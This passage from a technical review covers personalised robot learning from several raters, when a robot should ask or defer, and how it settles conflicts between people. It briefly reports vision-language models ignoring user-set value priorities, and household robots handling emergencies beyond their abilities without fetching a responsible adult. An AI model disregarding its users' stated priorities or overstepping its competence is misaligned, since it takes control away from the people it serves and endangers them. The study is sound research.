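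The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one simulation, the researchers fitted five reward functions from rankings of six items, a case the condition does not cover, and they report that the method still worked. The guarantee also assumes that people rank as the model predicts. Real raters may choose the top two carefully and rush through the rest, which would make the lower positions noisier than the model allows for.

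Myers and colleagues tested whether a second reward function was worth having by simulating 100 pairs of raters, each pair giving 15 rankings of six clips. With two reward functions, the error in the estimated weights fell as rankings came in. With one, the median error hardly changed and the mean rose. The model with two was bound to do better on this measure, because a single set of weights can't match two different ones however much data it has. But the limitation also matters in practice, since a robot that serves both raters can't match both their preferences with a single set of weights.

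The engineer has to choose M in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest trying several values and comparing the fits.

### Choosing which clips to show

Ranking six videos takes a while, so it is worth choosing them well. Myers and colleagues pick the set whose answer should reveal the most about the reward functions and their shares. The information in an answer is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward functions),

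where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is of the answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the reward functions and their shares. A simpler case shows the idea. Suppose the robot is comparing two paths at a time and knows only that the rater is equally likely to be user 1 or user 2.

| Paths compared | Robot's uncertainty | Uncertainty if it knew the user | Information |
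|---|---|---|---|
| Close and wide | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Close and middle | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Two nearly identical close paths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The third question wastes time because the rater doesn't know the answer either. An older rule, volume removal, can favour such questions. In simulations with a spacecraft-landing game, the information rule needed about 35% less data than random questions and 60% less than volume removal.

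The banana study tested the rule with people. The researchers filmed a real robot placing a banana in 351 ways, varying the shelf, the speed, the grip and the exact position. Twenty-six people took part in 13 pairs. Each pair ranked 15 sets of six clips chosen by the information rule, 15 chosen at random, and ten more that the researchers kept for testing. For each set, one of the two people was picked at random to answer, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the researchers did not give the program that person's identity.

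The chosen questions led to significantly faster learning early on, but by the fifteenth ranking the two methods predicted the test rankings about equally well. Overall, choosing the questions reduced the number of rankings needed by about 10%, or one or two out of 15. In a second study, 24 people ranked spacecraft landings after being told that the goal was either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the reduction was about 35%. Myers and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction with the banana to an easier task, in which the clips differed in only a few ways.

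These studies measured how well the program predicted rankings. Nobody had the real arm shelve a banana using the learned rewards.

### A code for each rater

An engineer who knows which answers came from the same person can do without long rankings. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use this to give each rater a code, much like the style codes of the previous section. One network, the encoder, reads several of a person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over that person's code z. A second network scores a state using both the state and the code. Training maximises

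E[log P(answers | z)] − λ KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards codes that help predict the person's answers. The second penalises the encoder's distribution q for differing from a standard bell curve p, which keeps the codes in a compact range. The encoder infers a newcomer's code from their answers to a few questions, and a single policy takes that code as an input.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of each person's rewards, which makes it hard to train one policy for everybody. Poddar and colleagues found that it helped to replace each raw score with the average probability that the state would beat others from the dataset. This amounts to a separate Borda count for each person. For user 1, with β = 5, the close, middle and wide paths would score 0.91, 0.58 and 0.02. Everyone's scores lie between 0 and 1, but they also depend on which other paths are in the dataset.

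The researchers tested variational preference learning (VPL) in simulation and with simulated raters. A point had to reach a preferred goal in a maze, an arm had to put a box in one of two places, and a home robot had to put a bowl in one of five. Models with a single reward averaged the goals or settled on one. VPL usually inferred the right place, and in the maze it did about as well as a policy given the true goals. Choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many questions. The home tasks were simpler than they sound because the robot already had its movements and only had to pick a destination.

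### When training leaves the code unused

VPL can fail without obvious warning. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the encoder sometimes gives every rater the same code, so the model reduces to one reward for everybody. This failure, called posterior collapse, occurred in chatbot data where simulated raters judged replies by different standards, such as honesty or helpfulness. The table gives the share of preferences predicted correctly with the larger of the paper's two language models. SPL is the paper's proposed fix for VPL.

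| Raters | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, choosing between pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, judging varied replies | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, judging varied replies | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types, no part of the code varied between raters in any run, regardless of the language model or penalty weight λ. With two types, the code varied in some runs, including those in the table, but VPL still predicted no better than a single reward. So a code that varies between raters is not enough to show that personalisation works.

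Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the scoring network stops using the code. Varied, noisy answers are hard to compress into a code, so early in training the code is unreliable and the network learns to ignore it. The network also receives the full replies as input and can predict many answers without the code. Once the code is useless, the penalty pushes it to the same value for everyone. Lowering the penalty does not reliably prevent this. With two types, the code collapsed at the lowest penalty they tried but stayed active at a penalty ten times higher.

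The fix creates an imaginary opposite of each rater by reversing all of that rater's answers. Training encourages the codes for the rater and the opposite to be mirror images. An engineer can check any model of this kind in the same way, by reversing one person's answers. If the code hardly changes, the model has not learned anything about that person.

There is some evidence of the same failure on simulated robots. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) trained VPL on a kitchen scene where one simulated rater wanted the microwave opened and another wanted the kettle moved. VPL correctly predicted 63.2% of the first rater's answers and 37.6% of the second's. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the model made the same predictions for two raters who always gave opposite answers. Kalra and colleagues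 use "collapse" for a cruder failure, in which the encoder began to output invalid numbers and training broke down. Giving the encoder fewer answers at a time often prevented this.

### Shared directions of preference

Kalra and colleagues propose P3L, a method that can work without rater identities. A network first turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ(τ). In the anonymous version, the network trains without any ratings, by learning to give similar numbers to two partly hidden copies of the same trajectory. For each comparison, the program subtracts the numbers of the rejected trajectory from those of the preferred one. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. It keeps each direction and its opposite, since one rater may want more of what another wants less of.

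A newcomer answers some comparisons, and each direction w_i gets the weight

k_i ∝ exp(average of log σ(w_i · [φ(A) − φ(B)])),

where A is the trajectory the newcomer preferred and B the one they rejected. Directions that predict the newcomer's answers well get more weight. The newcomer's reward is then a weighted sum along the directions.

In the cup example, φ can be speed and clearance. Subtracting the rejected path's features from the preferred path's gives (1, −1) for a rater who prefers the close path and (−1, 1) for one who prefers the wide path. Both differences lie on the same line, which becomes a direction running from "faster and closer" to "slower and farther". After a newcomer picks the close path, the "faster and closer" end gets a weight of 0.80 and the other end gets 0.20. The two partly cancel, leaving a reward that favours the close path. The newcomer can answer any number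 of questions because the formula uses an average.

This arithmetic also shows why the method can work without raters' names. Reversing an answer reverses the difference but leaves it on the same line. When raters split evenly, their answers therefore have almost no effect on the directions, which mainly reflect how the trajectories differ. The limits of anonymous comparisons still apply to the anonymous version, which finds the main ways in which trajectories vary and uses the newcomer's own answers to choose between them.

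When the raters' identities are known, P3L can use them to train the first network to give similar numbers to trajectories preferred by the same rater. Results from a simulated kitchen with two, three or four tasks, and one rater per task, show how much this matters.

| Method | Answers predicted (2 / 3 / 4 tasks) | Policy success (2 / 3 / 4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 50% / 53% / 55% | 27% / 18% / 0% |
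| VPL | 50% / 51% / 52% | 36% / 13% / 10% |
| P3L without identities | 90% / 83% / 72% | 33% / 24% / 5% |
| P3L with identities | 100% / 84% / 78% | 83% / 80% / 66% |

With four tasks, the anonymous version predicted 72% of a person's answers, and the version with identities predicted 78%. But the anonymous version's policies did what the person wanted 5% of the time, compared with 66% for the version with identities. Prediction accuracy alone would have made the two versions seem nearly equal. Predicting a comparison only requires ranking two recorded trajectories, whereas a policy is trained to get the highest reward it can, and a slightly wrong reward can lead it to do something no rater asked for.

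Anonymity mattered less on a simpler task, in which an arm reached for one of four goals. The anonymous version predicted 93.5% of answers and got an average reward of 28.6, compared with 31.7 with identities and 20.4 for the better of two VPL policies. A likely reason is that reaching trajectories differ mainly in where they end, which is what the raters cared about, while kitchen trajectories differ in many ways that didn't matter to any rater.

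Each newcomer answered 60 comparisons in the reaching task and 180 in the four-task kitchen. A person with limited time or energy is unlikely to answer 180, though in the reaching task accuracy stayed near 90% with far fewer than 60.

### Pooled, grouped and individual models

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of one shared model, a few group models and a separate model for each person. Its method, PREC, is meant for devices such as powered exoskeletons, which need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States. A manufacturer can't easily validate and evaluate a personal policy for every customer, so PREC lets it fix the number of policies in advance.

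PREC first trains a network on everyone's trajectories to predict how the robot's state will change at the next step. This training uses no ratings, so rating errors can't affect it. Each group then gets its own small reward network on top of the shared one. Expectation-maximisation assigns each person to one group, but everyone also counts with a weight of 0.05 in the groups they don't belong to. If a group has only three of 30 people, the other 27 together count as 1.35 more people, so the group's reward doesn't depend entirely on a few labels.

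All the users and robots were simulated, and the robots were four standard walking and running models. For each robot, the researchers scripted 30 users who weighted three qualities differently, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait. The users labelled single trajectories good or bad rather than comparing them, and called a trajectory good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Each user gave 50 labels on two of the robots and 100 on the other two. In some runs the researchers added noise that altered 16% or 28% of the labels, imitating slips, skipped questions, uncertainty near the threshold and too much attention to the end of a trajectory.

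The experiments compared PREC with two, three and five groups against a single pooled model, a more stable version of pooling, a separate model for each user, VPL, and a model that learned an identity code for each user. The measures of policy performance were mean utility, the geometric mean of utility, and the average utility of the worst-off 30% (nine people).

Without added noise, PREC with three or five groups beat every rival method on all four robots and all three measures. This largely held with noise. The comparison with VPL is the least reliable, because the researchers had to rebuild VPL to use good-or-bad labels.

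PREC's parts mattered more on some robots than on others. Removing both the shared network and the small weights for outsiders cut the score of the worst-off users from 0.48 to 0.19 on one two-legged robot, but only from 0.57 to 0.56 on a running robot.

PREC also grouped users better than methods that first estimate each person's preferences and then cluster the estimates. The advantage was slight with two groups. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how well separated the groups are (the maximum is 1). The best rival method scored 0.27, even though it was given the three true qualities. Estimates from 50 labels are unreliable, and clustering them afterwards cannot correct their errors. PREC instead uses each person's group to help interpret that person's labels.

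### Why groups won, and when they stopped winning

When labels are scarce, group models perform best because of the trade-off described earlier, in which pooling data reduces noise but ignores how people differ. A group model is less noisy than an individual one, and it ignores less variation than a single model of the whole population because people differ less within a group.

To put numbers on this, suppose one label estimates a weight with a typical error of 1. People's true weights typically differ by 0.3 from the average of all 30 users, but by only 0.1 from the average of their own group of six. The mean squared errors are then:

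| Labels per person | Individual model | Group of six | All 30 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.093 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

Individual models start to outperform group models when each rater has provided about 83 labels. This crossover would come sooner if raters within each group varied more, and later if the labels were noisier. The calculation assumes that every rater is in the right group, which is harder to achieve with ten labels per rater than with 50.

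Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of labels for the one-legged robot. With 10 to 50 labels per user, the group models did much better overall than the pooled or individual models. The individual models improved steadily as labels were added, and at 500 labels per user they had the highest mean utility and geometric mean.

The pooled model behaved less predictably. With few labels, it scored best or close to best for the worst-off users, but that score dropped sharply between 100 and 500 labels. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing number of conflicting labels. As more labels made the fitted reward more precise, the robot may have moved from a bland gait that nobody minded much to one that suited the majority.

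All 30 scripted users applied the same threshold of 0.5, but real raters differ in how strict they are. If two people both score a trajectory at 0.6, one may call it good while the other, who wants at least 0.7, calls it bad. PREC could then put them in different groups even though they want the same thing. Comparisons avoid this problem because a rater's strictness applies equally to both clips.

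### Which model to start with

The choice depends mostly on whether the engineer can link each person's answers, how many answers each person gives, and how many policies the team can validate.

| Answers linked to a person? | Labels per person | Policies the team can validate | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any number | One | Pool the answers and check the fit pair by pair |
| No | Any number | A few | Collect rankings of six or more and fit a mixture |
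| Yes | Up to about 50 | One | Fit group rewards, then choose one policy by a welfare measure |
| Yes | Up to about 50 | A few | Fit one reward and one policy per group |
| Yes | Several hundred | A few | Use groups, and check them against individual rewards to find people they serve badly |
| Yes | Several hundred | One per person | Fit individual rewards |

The label counts come from one simulated robot and three qualities, so they are only a rough guide. A reward with 20 features would need more labels per person. With between 50 and several hundred labels per person, the engineer can hold back a fifth of each person's answers and check whether the pooled, group or individual model predicts them best. The kitchen results show that this test is not enough, so the engineer should also run the policies and ask people to judge the results.

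Every method here that uses rater identities can work with the codes recommended earlier, so nobody has to store names. If privacy rules forbid even codes, a long ranking still links a few judgements to one person.

At the earlier estimate of 300 trials per policy, testing 30 individual policies takes 9,000 trials. VPL trains only one policy, but that policy can behave differently for every possible code, so testing it at one code is little evidence of how it will behave at another. An engineer could restrict such a policy to, say, five codes, test it thoroughly at each one, and assign each user the nearest code.

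## When the robot should wait, ask or leave the choice to people

An engineer can limit a policy to five tested style codes, but the robot still has to choose one for the person it is serving, and sometimes it won't know which. It can guess, compromise or ask. The best choice depends on how sure the robot is, how bad a wrong guess would be and how much the question would bother the person. If two people are present and want different things, asking may not settle which style to use.

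### One user whose wishes are uncertain

Suppose a right guess earns 1, a wrong one costs L, and asking costs c but settles the matter. If the robot is right with probability p, guessing is worth

p − (1 − p)L,

while asking is worth 1 − c. Guessing is better only when

p > 1 − c/(1 + L).

With L = 1 and c = 0.1, the robot should act without asking only if it is more than 95% sure. The threshold changes with both costs:

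| Cost of a wrong guess | Easy question (c = 0.1) | Annoying question (c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 90% | 60% |
| L = 1 | 95% | 80% |
| L = 9 | 99% | 96% |

In the original cup example, a wrong path scored 0, so L = 0. Setting L = 1 would suit a user who would rather go without coffee than have the arm pass the wrong way. When a mistake is serious enough, the robot should ask even if it is nearly certain of the answer and the question is annoying.

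A good compromise changes this. Suppose the middle path is worth 0.7 to every type of user. At c = 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so it still beats the middle path, and the threshold stays at 95%. At c = 0.4, asking is worth only 0.6, and the robot should never ask. It should take the middle path unless a guess is worth more than 0.7, which for L = 1 means

2p − 1 > 0.7, or p > 85%.

When c is above 0.3, the robot should compromise instead of asking. An engineer who compares asking only with guessing will therefore build a robot that asks too often.

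The calculation so far covers one trip with the cup. If the answer holds for the next ten trips, a question with c = 0.4 reduces the value of each trip by only 0.04. Asking once is then worth 9.6 over the ten trips, compared with 7 for the middle path, and the threshold for guessing rises to 98% if the robot would learn nothing from its mistakes. So a robot should ask early about lasting preferences and seldom ask about things that matter only once. Waiting can be better than asking or guessing if the person is about to reveal the answer anyway, as when the hand-finishing robot held its box still until the user had moved.

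### Overconfidence and tiring questions

The rule can lead to the wrong choice if the robot's estimate of p is inaccurate. Suppose the robot assigns 99% to a kind of guess that is right only 80% of the time. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, it will act, which is worth 0.6 on average, although asking would be worth 0.9. An underconfident robot loses less. If it assigns 80% to guesses that are right 99% of the time, it will ask and get 0.9, when acting would average 0.98.

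The methods described so far are also more likely to make the robot overconfident than underconfident. They can count ten instances of one habit as ten separate pieces of evidence, or become 99% sure of a type that describes the person badly. The robot can check for overconfidence by asking anyway on a small random share of the occasions when it is confident. If it averaged 95% confidence on 60 such occasions, about three of its predictions should be wrong. Nine wrong predictions would suggest that it is right only about 85% of the time.

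The rule also assumes that people answer correctly, but many students in the driving experiment could not recognise their own driving style. If people's answers are right 90% of the time, asking at c = 0.1 is worth 0.7, no more than taking the middle path. Showing the person two short replays may get a better answer than asking in words.

The workload of answering a robot's questions also varies from moment to moment. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) measured this workload for a robot that picks up food with a fork and can ask the user which of six ways to try. The study included 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Each person answered questions from a "robot" every minute or two, sometimes while adding numbers or transcribing a video. Some questions were multiple-choice,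 some required drawing a box around a piece of food, and some asked why an attempt had failed. After each question, people rated their workload. On a normalised scale, the ratings averaged 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference.

The researchers then fitted a model that predicts workload from recent questions, their difficulty and what else the person is doing. The robot asks when

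G > w × predicted workload,

where w is a scaling factor. G is the worst-case gap between the two best actions: an optimistic estimate for the second-best minus a pessimistic estimate for the best. Suppose the robot expects its best way of picking up a carrot to work 70% of the time and the next best 60%, each give or take 20 points. G is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If experience narrows the margins to five points, G falls to zero and the robot stops asking. The uncertainty here is about what will work rather than what the user wants, but the trade-off is the same.

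In a study with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, a robot that sometimes asked had a success rate 26% higher than one that never asked. It also raised users' workload 47% less than one that always asked.

In simulations, a robot that never asked had an average task score of 0.29, and one that always asked scored 0.73. A robot that used a workload model to decide when to ask did so 87% of the time and scored 0.67 when the model was fitted to people without limitations. When the model was fitted to the therapists and people with limitations, the robot asked less often and scored only 0.34. Sparing people questions in this way may give the worst service to those who need it most, so making the questions easier to answer seems better than dropping them.

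### Several people who disagree

*REX* (2024) describes a household robot that gets conflicting instructions from family members about a kitchen counter. The robot can learn who wants the counter by asking, but the answers won't resolve the conflict. The same is true when two users are both at the table.

This table lists several ways to settle the disagreement. The last row assumes that user 1 only cares that the coffee arrives by a certain time and would accept the wide path if the arm started earlier.

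| Way of settling it | Worth to user 1 | Worth to user 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging: the middle path every time | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Taking turns: close one day, wide the next | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priority for user 2: always the wide path | 0 | 1 |
| Negotiation: the wide path with an earlier start | 0.9 | 1 |

Averaging beats taking turns here because the middle path is a good compromise. If the middle path were worth only 0.4 to each user, as in the earlier case where the table edge slowed the arm, taking turns would be better. The banana teachers would also do better to alternate between the top and bottom shelves. Taking turns gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, because the date determines whose turn it is. But it works only for choices that recur and matter about equally each time. If the close path frightens user 2 today, a calm delivery tomorrow doesn't make up for it.

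Giving one person priority makes sense when the consequences fall mostly on them. If the arm passes user 2's chair, user 1 loses a few seconds and user 2 has a machine moving past their face, so user 2 has the better claim to decide. Responsibility can also justify priority, as when a parent overrules a child about a hot drink. These two grounds can favour different people. In the frailty assessment described earlier, the older adult might fall, but the caregiver is responsible for the result. Someone has to rank the claims in advance, and the people who will live with the ranking are better placed to do it than the engineer.

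Negotiation is the only row in which both users get more than 0.7, because it adds an option that wasn't on the list. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a resident with a cold who has asked for no air conditioning in the living room. When another resident wants it on, the robot should offer to cool the second resident's own room instead. Negotiation takes time, and the robot has to know enough about the house to come up with an alternative. It also favours people who argue well or refuse to compromise.

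A sensible order is to apply the safety limits first and then look for an option that nobody minds. If there is none, the person who bears most of the consequences can decide. If everyone has about the same at stake, the robot can average their preferences or let them take turns.

### Weighing people's reasons

All four methods work with what people want and ignore why they want it. Civit and colleagues use gradual argumentation, which gives every reason a strength and lets reasons support or attack one another. In their frailty assessment, the robot has to decide whether to repeat a test that went wrong. It proceeds as follows:

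1. Each option, "repeat" and "don't repeat", starts with a base score of 0.5.
2. The caregiver and the older adult each choose the arguments they agree with. The robot adds arguments from its own observations, such as a loss of balance. Each gets a base score between 0 and 1.
3. For each argument or option, the program adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. Call the result E.
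4. A base score τ then becomes a final strength of

   τ + (1 − τ) E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive, or τ − τ E²/(1 + E²) if it is not.

5. The robot takes the stronger option. If they tie, it can ask for more arguments or use another rule, such as taking the more efficient option.

In one example, the caregiver wants to repeat failed tests and gives two reasons: the tests take some getting used to, and people deserve a second chance. The older adult doesn't want to and gives one reason, a lack of time. Every base score is 0.5. For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. "Don't repeat" gets 0.4, so the robot repeats the tests.

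Then the older adult loses their balance. This observation supports the argument that there is a risk of falling, and raises that argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The risk argument attacks "repeat" and supports "don't repeat". E for "repeat" falls to −0.1, so the strength of "repeat" becomes 0.495 and the strength of "don't repeat" becomes 0.505. The robot changes its decision without any retraining.

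Anyone can check this arithmetic, which is an advantage over a neural network when a caregiver wants to know why the robot refused. But the outcome depends heavily on how somebody drew the links. Suppose that before the fall risk appears, the older adult adds two more reasons, that another appointment is soon and that a relative is waiting. In the researchers' diagram, both support the argument about time and raise its strength to 0.75, and "repeat" still wins, by 0.53 to 0.47. If the same three reasons all counted directly against repeating, "repeat" would lose by 0.4 to 0.6.

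The method has the robot ask only when the strengths are exactly equal, but I would also have it ask when they are as close as 0.505 to 0.495.

Civit and colleagues evaluated the method by working through every combination of active arguments, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older adult | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
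| The caregiver | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

The robot nearly always declines to repeat the test, whoever asks, mainly because any of several observations activates the fall-risk argument, making it active in 15 out of every 16 combinations. Without the arguments about falling, when the older adult wanted to repeat the test, the robot chose to repeat it in 25% of combinations and not to in 25%, with ties in the other 50%. When the caregiver wanted to repeat it, the figures were 39%, 50% and 11%. The combinations will not be equally common in a clinic, so these percentages don't predict how often a real robot would side with either person. The arguments came from design sessions with health professionals and care recipients, but nobody has yet asked people in such a dispute what they think of the resulting decisions.

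The base scores can also give one side an advantage. Civit and colleagues warn that giving a caregiver's medical arguments more weight, though it may seem reasonable, could systematically put the caregiver's preferences above the older adult's autonomy.

### How current models handle conflicting people

A robot has to notice a conflict before it can settle it. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the conflicts that people cause into four types: the target is missing, someone is using the space or object, an object is in the wrong state, or another person tries to give the robot orders. Each type has a short list of responses, such as waiting, finding another sink, switching to the new user, or telling the user and waiting for instructions.

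Their program first compares the scene with stored examples. If none is close enough, it calls a vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned on such conflicts.

| Method | All cases correct | Conflicts correct | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 50.0% | 5.0 s |
| COMMET | 87.3% | 77.2% | 1.8 s |

Even the better system got nearly a quarter of the conflicts wrong. GPT-4o is now an old model. The fine-tuned model alone was as accurate as the full system, though slightly slower.

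COMMET chooses a response by having a language model summarise the user's earlier choices in similar scenes. Li and colleagues do not report how accurate its predictions are. The design also implicitly gives priority to the user. If the user is in a hurry and somebody else is washing their hands at the sink, the researchers think the best response is to tell that person to leave. The system does not account for the preferences of the person at the sink.

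A household might try to settle such matters by giving the robot a principle, for instance that privacy comes before tidiness. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether ten vision-language models used in robotics would follow one. They generated 8,707 household scenes, each with a picture, some context and several reasonable actions that favour different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. When given no principle, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they rated privacy low.

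When researchers told a model to put first a value that its usual choice already favoured, it chose correctly 65% to 80% of the time. When the instruction went against its usual choice, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%, close to the 20% or so expected from random choice. Even when a model could identify which value an action served, it followed the instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. A family that told a robot using such a model to put privacy first would mostly get the robot's usual behaviour.

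These were small models, most with two to eight billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the largest ones. Fine-tuning on the scenes raised a two-billion-parameter model's score on the conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%. About 60% of the scenes show only one person, so the test is more about conflicts between values than conflicts between people.

*LUDIUS* directly tests conflicts between people, using much stronger models. A model controls a simulated household robot over six separate weeks and 750 scored episodes. One week, with 100 episodes, covers requests that affect several people.

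| Model | All episodes passed | Several-people episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 (best open model) | 69.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 13% |

Every frontier model did worst in that week. In the three weeks that cover ordinary household life, the best models from each provider passed about 88% of the episodes with an ambiguous instruction, where the robot has to work out or ask what one person means. They passed only 63% to 68% of the episodes that called for negotiation, where the robot has to reconcile two people's wishes.

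The benchmark's rules for asking are close to the threshold derived above. The robot may act on one guess about an ambiguous instruction if the action is reversible and low-risk. It must ask before throwing something away, changing a device setting or touching anything private. A robot that asks and then does nothing fails.

In one negotiation episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is, and Arthur then asks the robot to pass it to him. To succeed, the robot has to leave the notebook in place, explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as Arthur reading it there. A robot can also aim at an appropriate response and fail to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra failed 23 of the 100 episodes in the several-people week. A separate model judged that it had aimed at an appropriate response in 90 of the 100, so at least 13 of the failures came from mistakes in carrying out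 the response.

Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, which makes scoring reliable but simplifies the problem. Real families may settle the notebook question in several ways, and a robot that chose a reasonable one other than the expected outcome might fail the test. The residents are also language models with mostly scripted reactions, and are probably easier to satisfy than a real couple arguing.

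### How much control users want

Whether people want the control that deferring gives them is a separate question from whether the robot needs their help. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested how much control people want over a feeding robot. Ten people with mobility impairments used the robot, and eight more watched videos of it. In the least autonomous version, the user chose how the robot speared each piece of fruit, and how and when it brought the fork to their mouth. Other versions automated one of these decisions, sometimes with a deliberate error.

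Ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy, but the study had too few participants to show that users are indifferent, and their comments suggest that they disagreed. One disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, but still control the speed. Another wanted the robot to act alone and ask how to proceed only if something went wrong. People with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy. On average, participants said they would tolerate errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth.

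Those tolerances imply that the robot can ask less often than an engineer might expect. If a user accepts that the robot will drop three in ten pieces of fruit, it need not ask about each piece. But dropping a strawberry is a minor mistake, and these figures don't show how many errors people would accept with hot soup.

It also matters who has control when the user doesn't. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 young adults to imagine four household robots and rate on a five-point scale how much control they would feel. By the researchers' estimates, compared with a robot that the user steers, ratings fell by about:

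- 0.9 points if the user taught the robot and it then acted alone
- 1.9 points if the manufacturer programmed it and it acted alone
- 2.0 points if an outside professional steered it.

In a small survey about imaginary robots, people lost much less of their sense of control to a robot they had taught themselves. They preferred more control for riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. Nearly all the participants had at least some college education. If the result holds, though, a robot that learned how to behave from strangers may feel like somebody else's robot even if it asks politely, and asking its user to teach it a few things could help more than asking permission.

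*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a later feeding robot that let users decide how much it did on its own. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues developed it with two people who have quadriplegia. By default, the robot waits for the user between stages of a bite, but the user can have it continue automatically, pause it at any time or steer the arm directly.

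One of these two co-designers ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. In some lighting the robot couldn't find his face reliably, and he didn't want it approaching his eyes on its own, so at some meals he steered the fork himself. This took many small movements until he found a resting position from which rotating a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. He still found the robot empowering, and he particularly disliked the idea of a robot that kept repeating a failed attempt when he could have taken over. At other meals he let it do most of the work. He is only one user, and a very committed one, but his choices suggest that people may want to decide between control and convenience at each meal.

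### Delay, burden and unequal answers

Deferring to people often slows the robot down, but much of the delay is avoidable. All the users of the cup robot want the mug off the shelf, so the arm can lift it while waiting for an answer about the path. The robot also needs a time limit and a default, such as taking the middle path if nobody answers within ten seconds. When there is no time to ask, the safety limits have to determine what the robot does. But a robot can also defer too little in an emergency. The most common safety failure in *LUDIUS* was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult who was at home.

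Burden is harder to dismiss, because the people who rely most on an assistive robot may find it hardest to answer. Some users of Nanavati and colleagues' robot controlled it by voice or with a mouth joystick, so they couldn't answer while chewing. A question that carries a penalty of 0.1 before the meal may carry one of 0.4 in the middle of a bite, which would make the middle path the better choice. The robot can save its questions for a pause and ask about lasting preferences before the meal starts. It can also learn how often a person wants it to speak up. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) includes this, along with speed and distance, among the preferences to collect from people with paralysis.

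A robot can sometimes tell what a person wants without asking. *Control Without Control* (2026) proposes that people can feel in control of a robot that responds to their natural signals, even if they never give it a command. The feeding robot in the 2020 study could already take an open mouth as a sign to approach. A robot can misread such signals, so the person also needs an easy way to stop it.

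The most serious objection to asking is that the robot will serve whoever answers. Suppose two users have the same right to answer, but user 1 always replies at once, while user 2 speaks through a device and replies in time in only 30% of cases. If the robot takes the middle path when both reply and follows user 1 when only user 1 does, user 1's average reward is 0.91 and user 2's is 0.21.

The remedy is for the robot to stop treating silence as consent. If it remembers what user 2 wanted before and uses that when user 2 doesn't answer, each user gets 0.7 again. It can also ask user 2 earlier and allow more time for a reply. Recording whose wishes prevailed each time takes almost no effort, and within a week or two the record would show that user 1 was getting the close path on most days.

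A record will not help someone who doesn't feel free to answer honestly. An older adult may agree to repeat a balance test because the caregiver is standing there, and the robot will detect no conflict. Asking each person separately before the session makes an honest answer more likely. If their answers differ on a matter such as the risk of a fall, the robot should stop the test and leave the decision to the two of them.

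## Testing personalised robots with the people who need them

An engineer can learn several rewards, match each user to one and decide when the robot should ask, and still not know whether any user is better off. A study of a personalised robot can support three separate claims: that people want different things, that the robot has learned what a particular person wants, and that the person is better served as a result. Users 1 and 2 may want different things, but the robot may mistake one for the other. Or the robot may predict both users' wishes perfectly in a room where neither would have minded the middle path, so personalisation doesn't help them.

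### What to compare the robot with

Suppose people rate four versions of the cup-carrying arm from 1 to 5. The two sets of ratings below are invented.

| Version of the arm | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| A good shared default | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The profile learned from this person | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| A profile learned from somebody else | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Settings this person chose directly | 4.2 | 4.2 |

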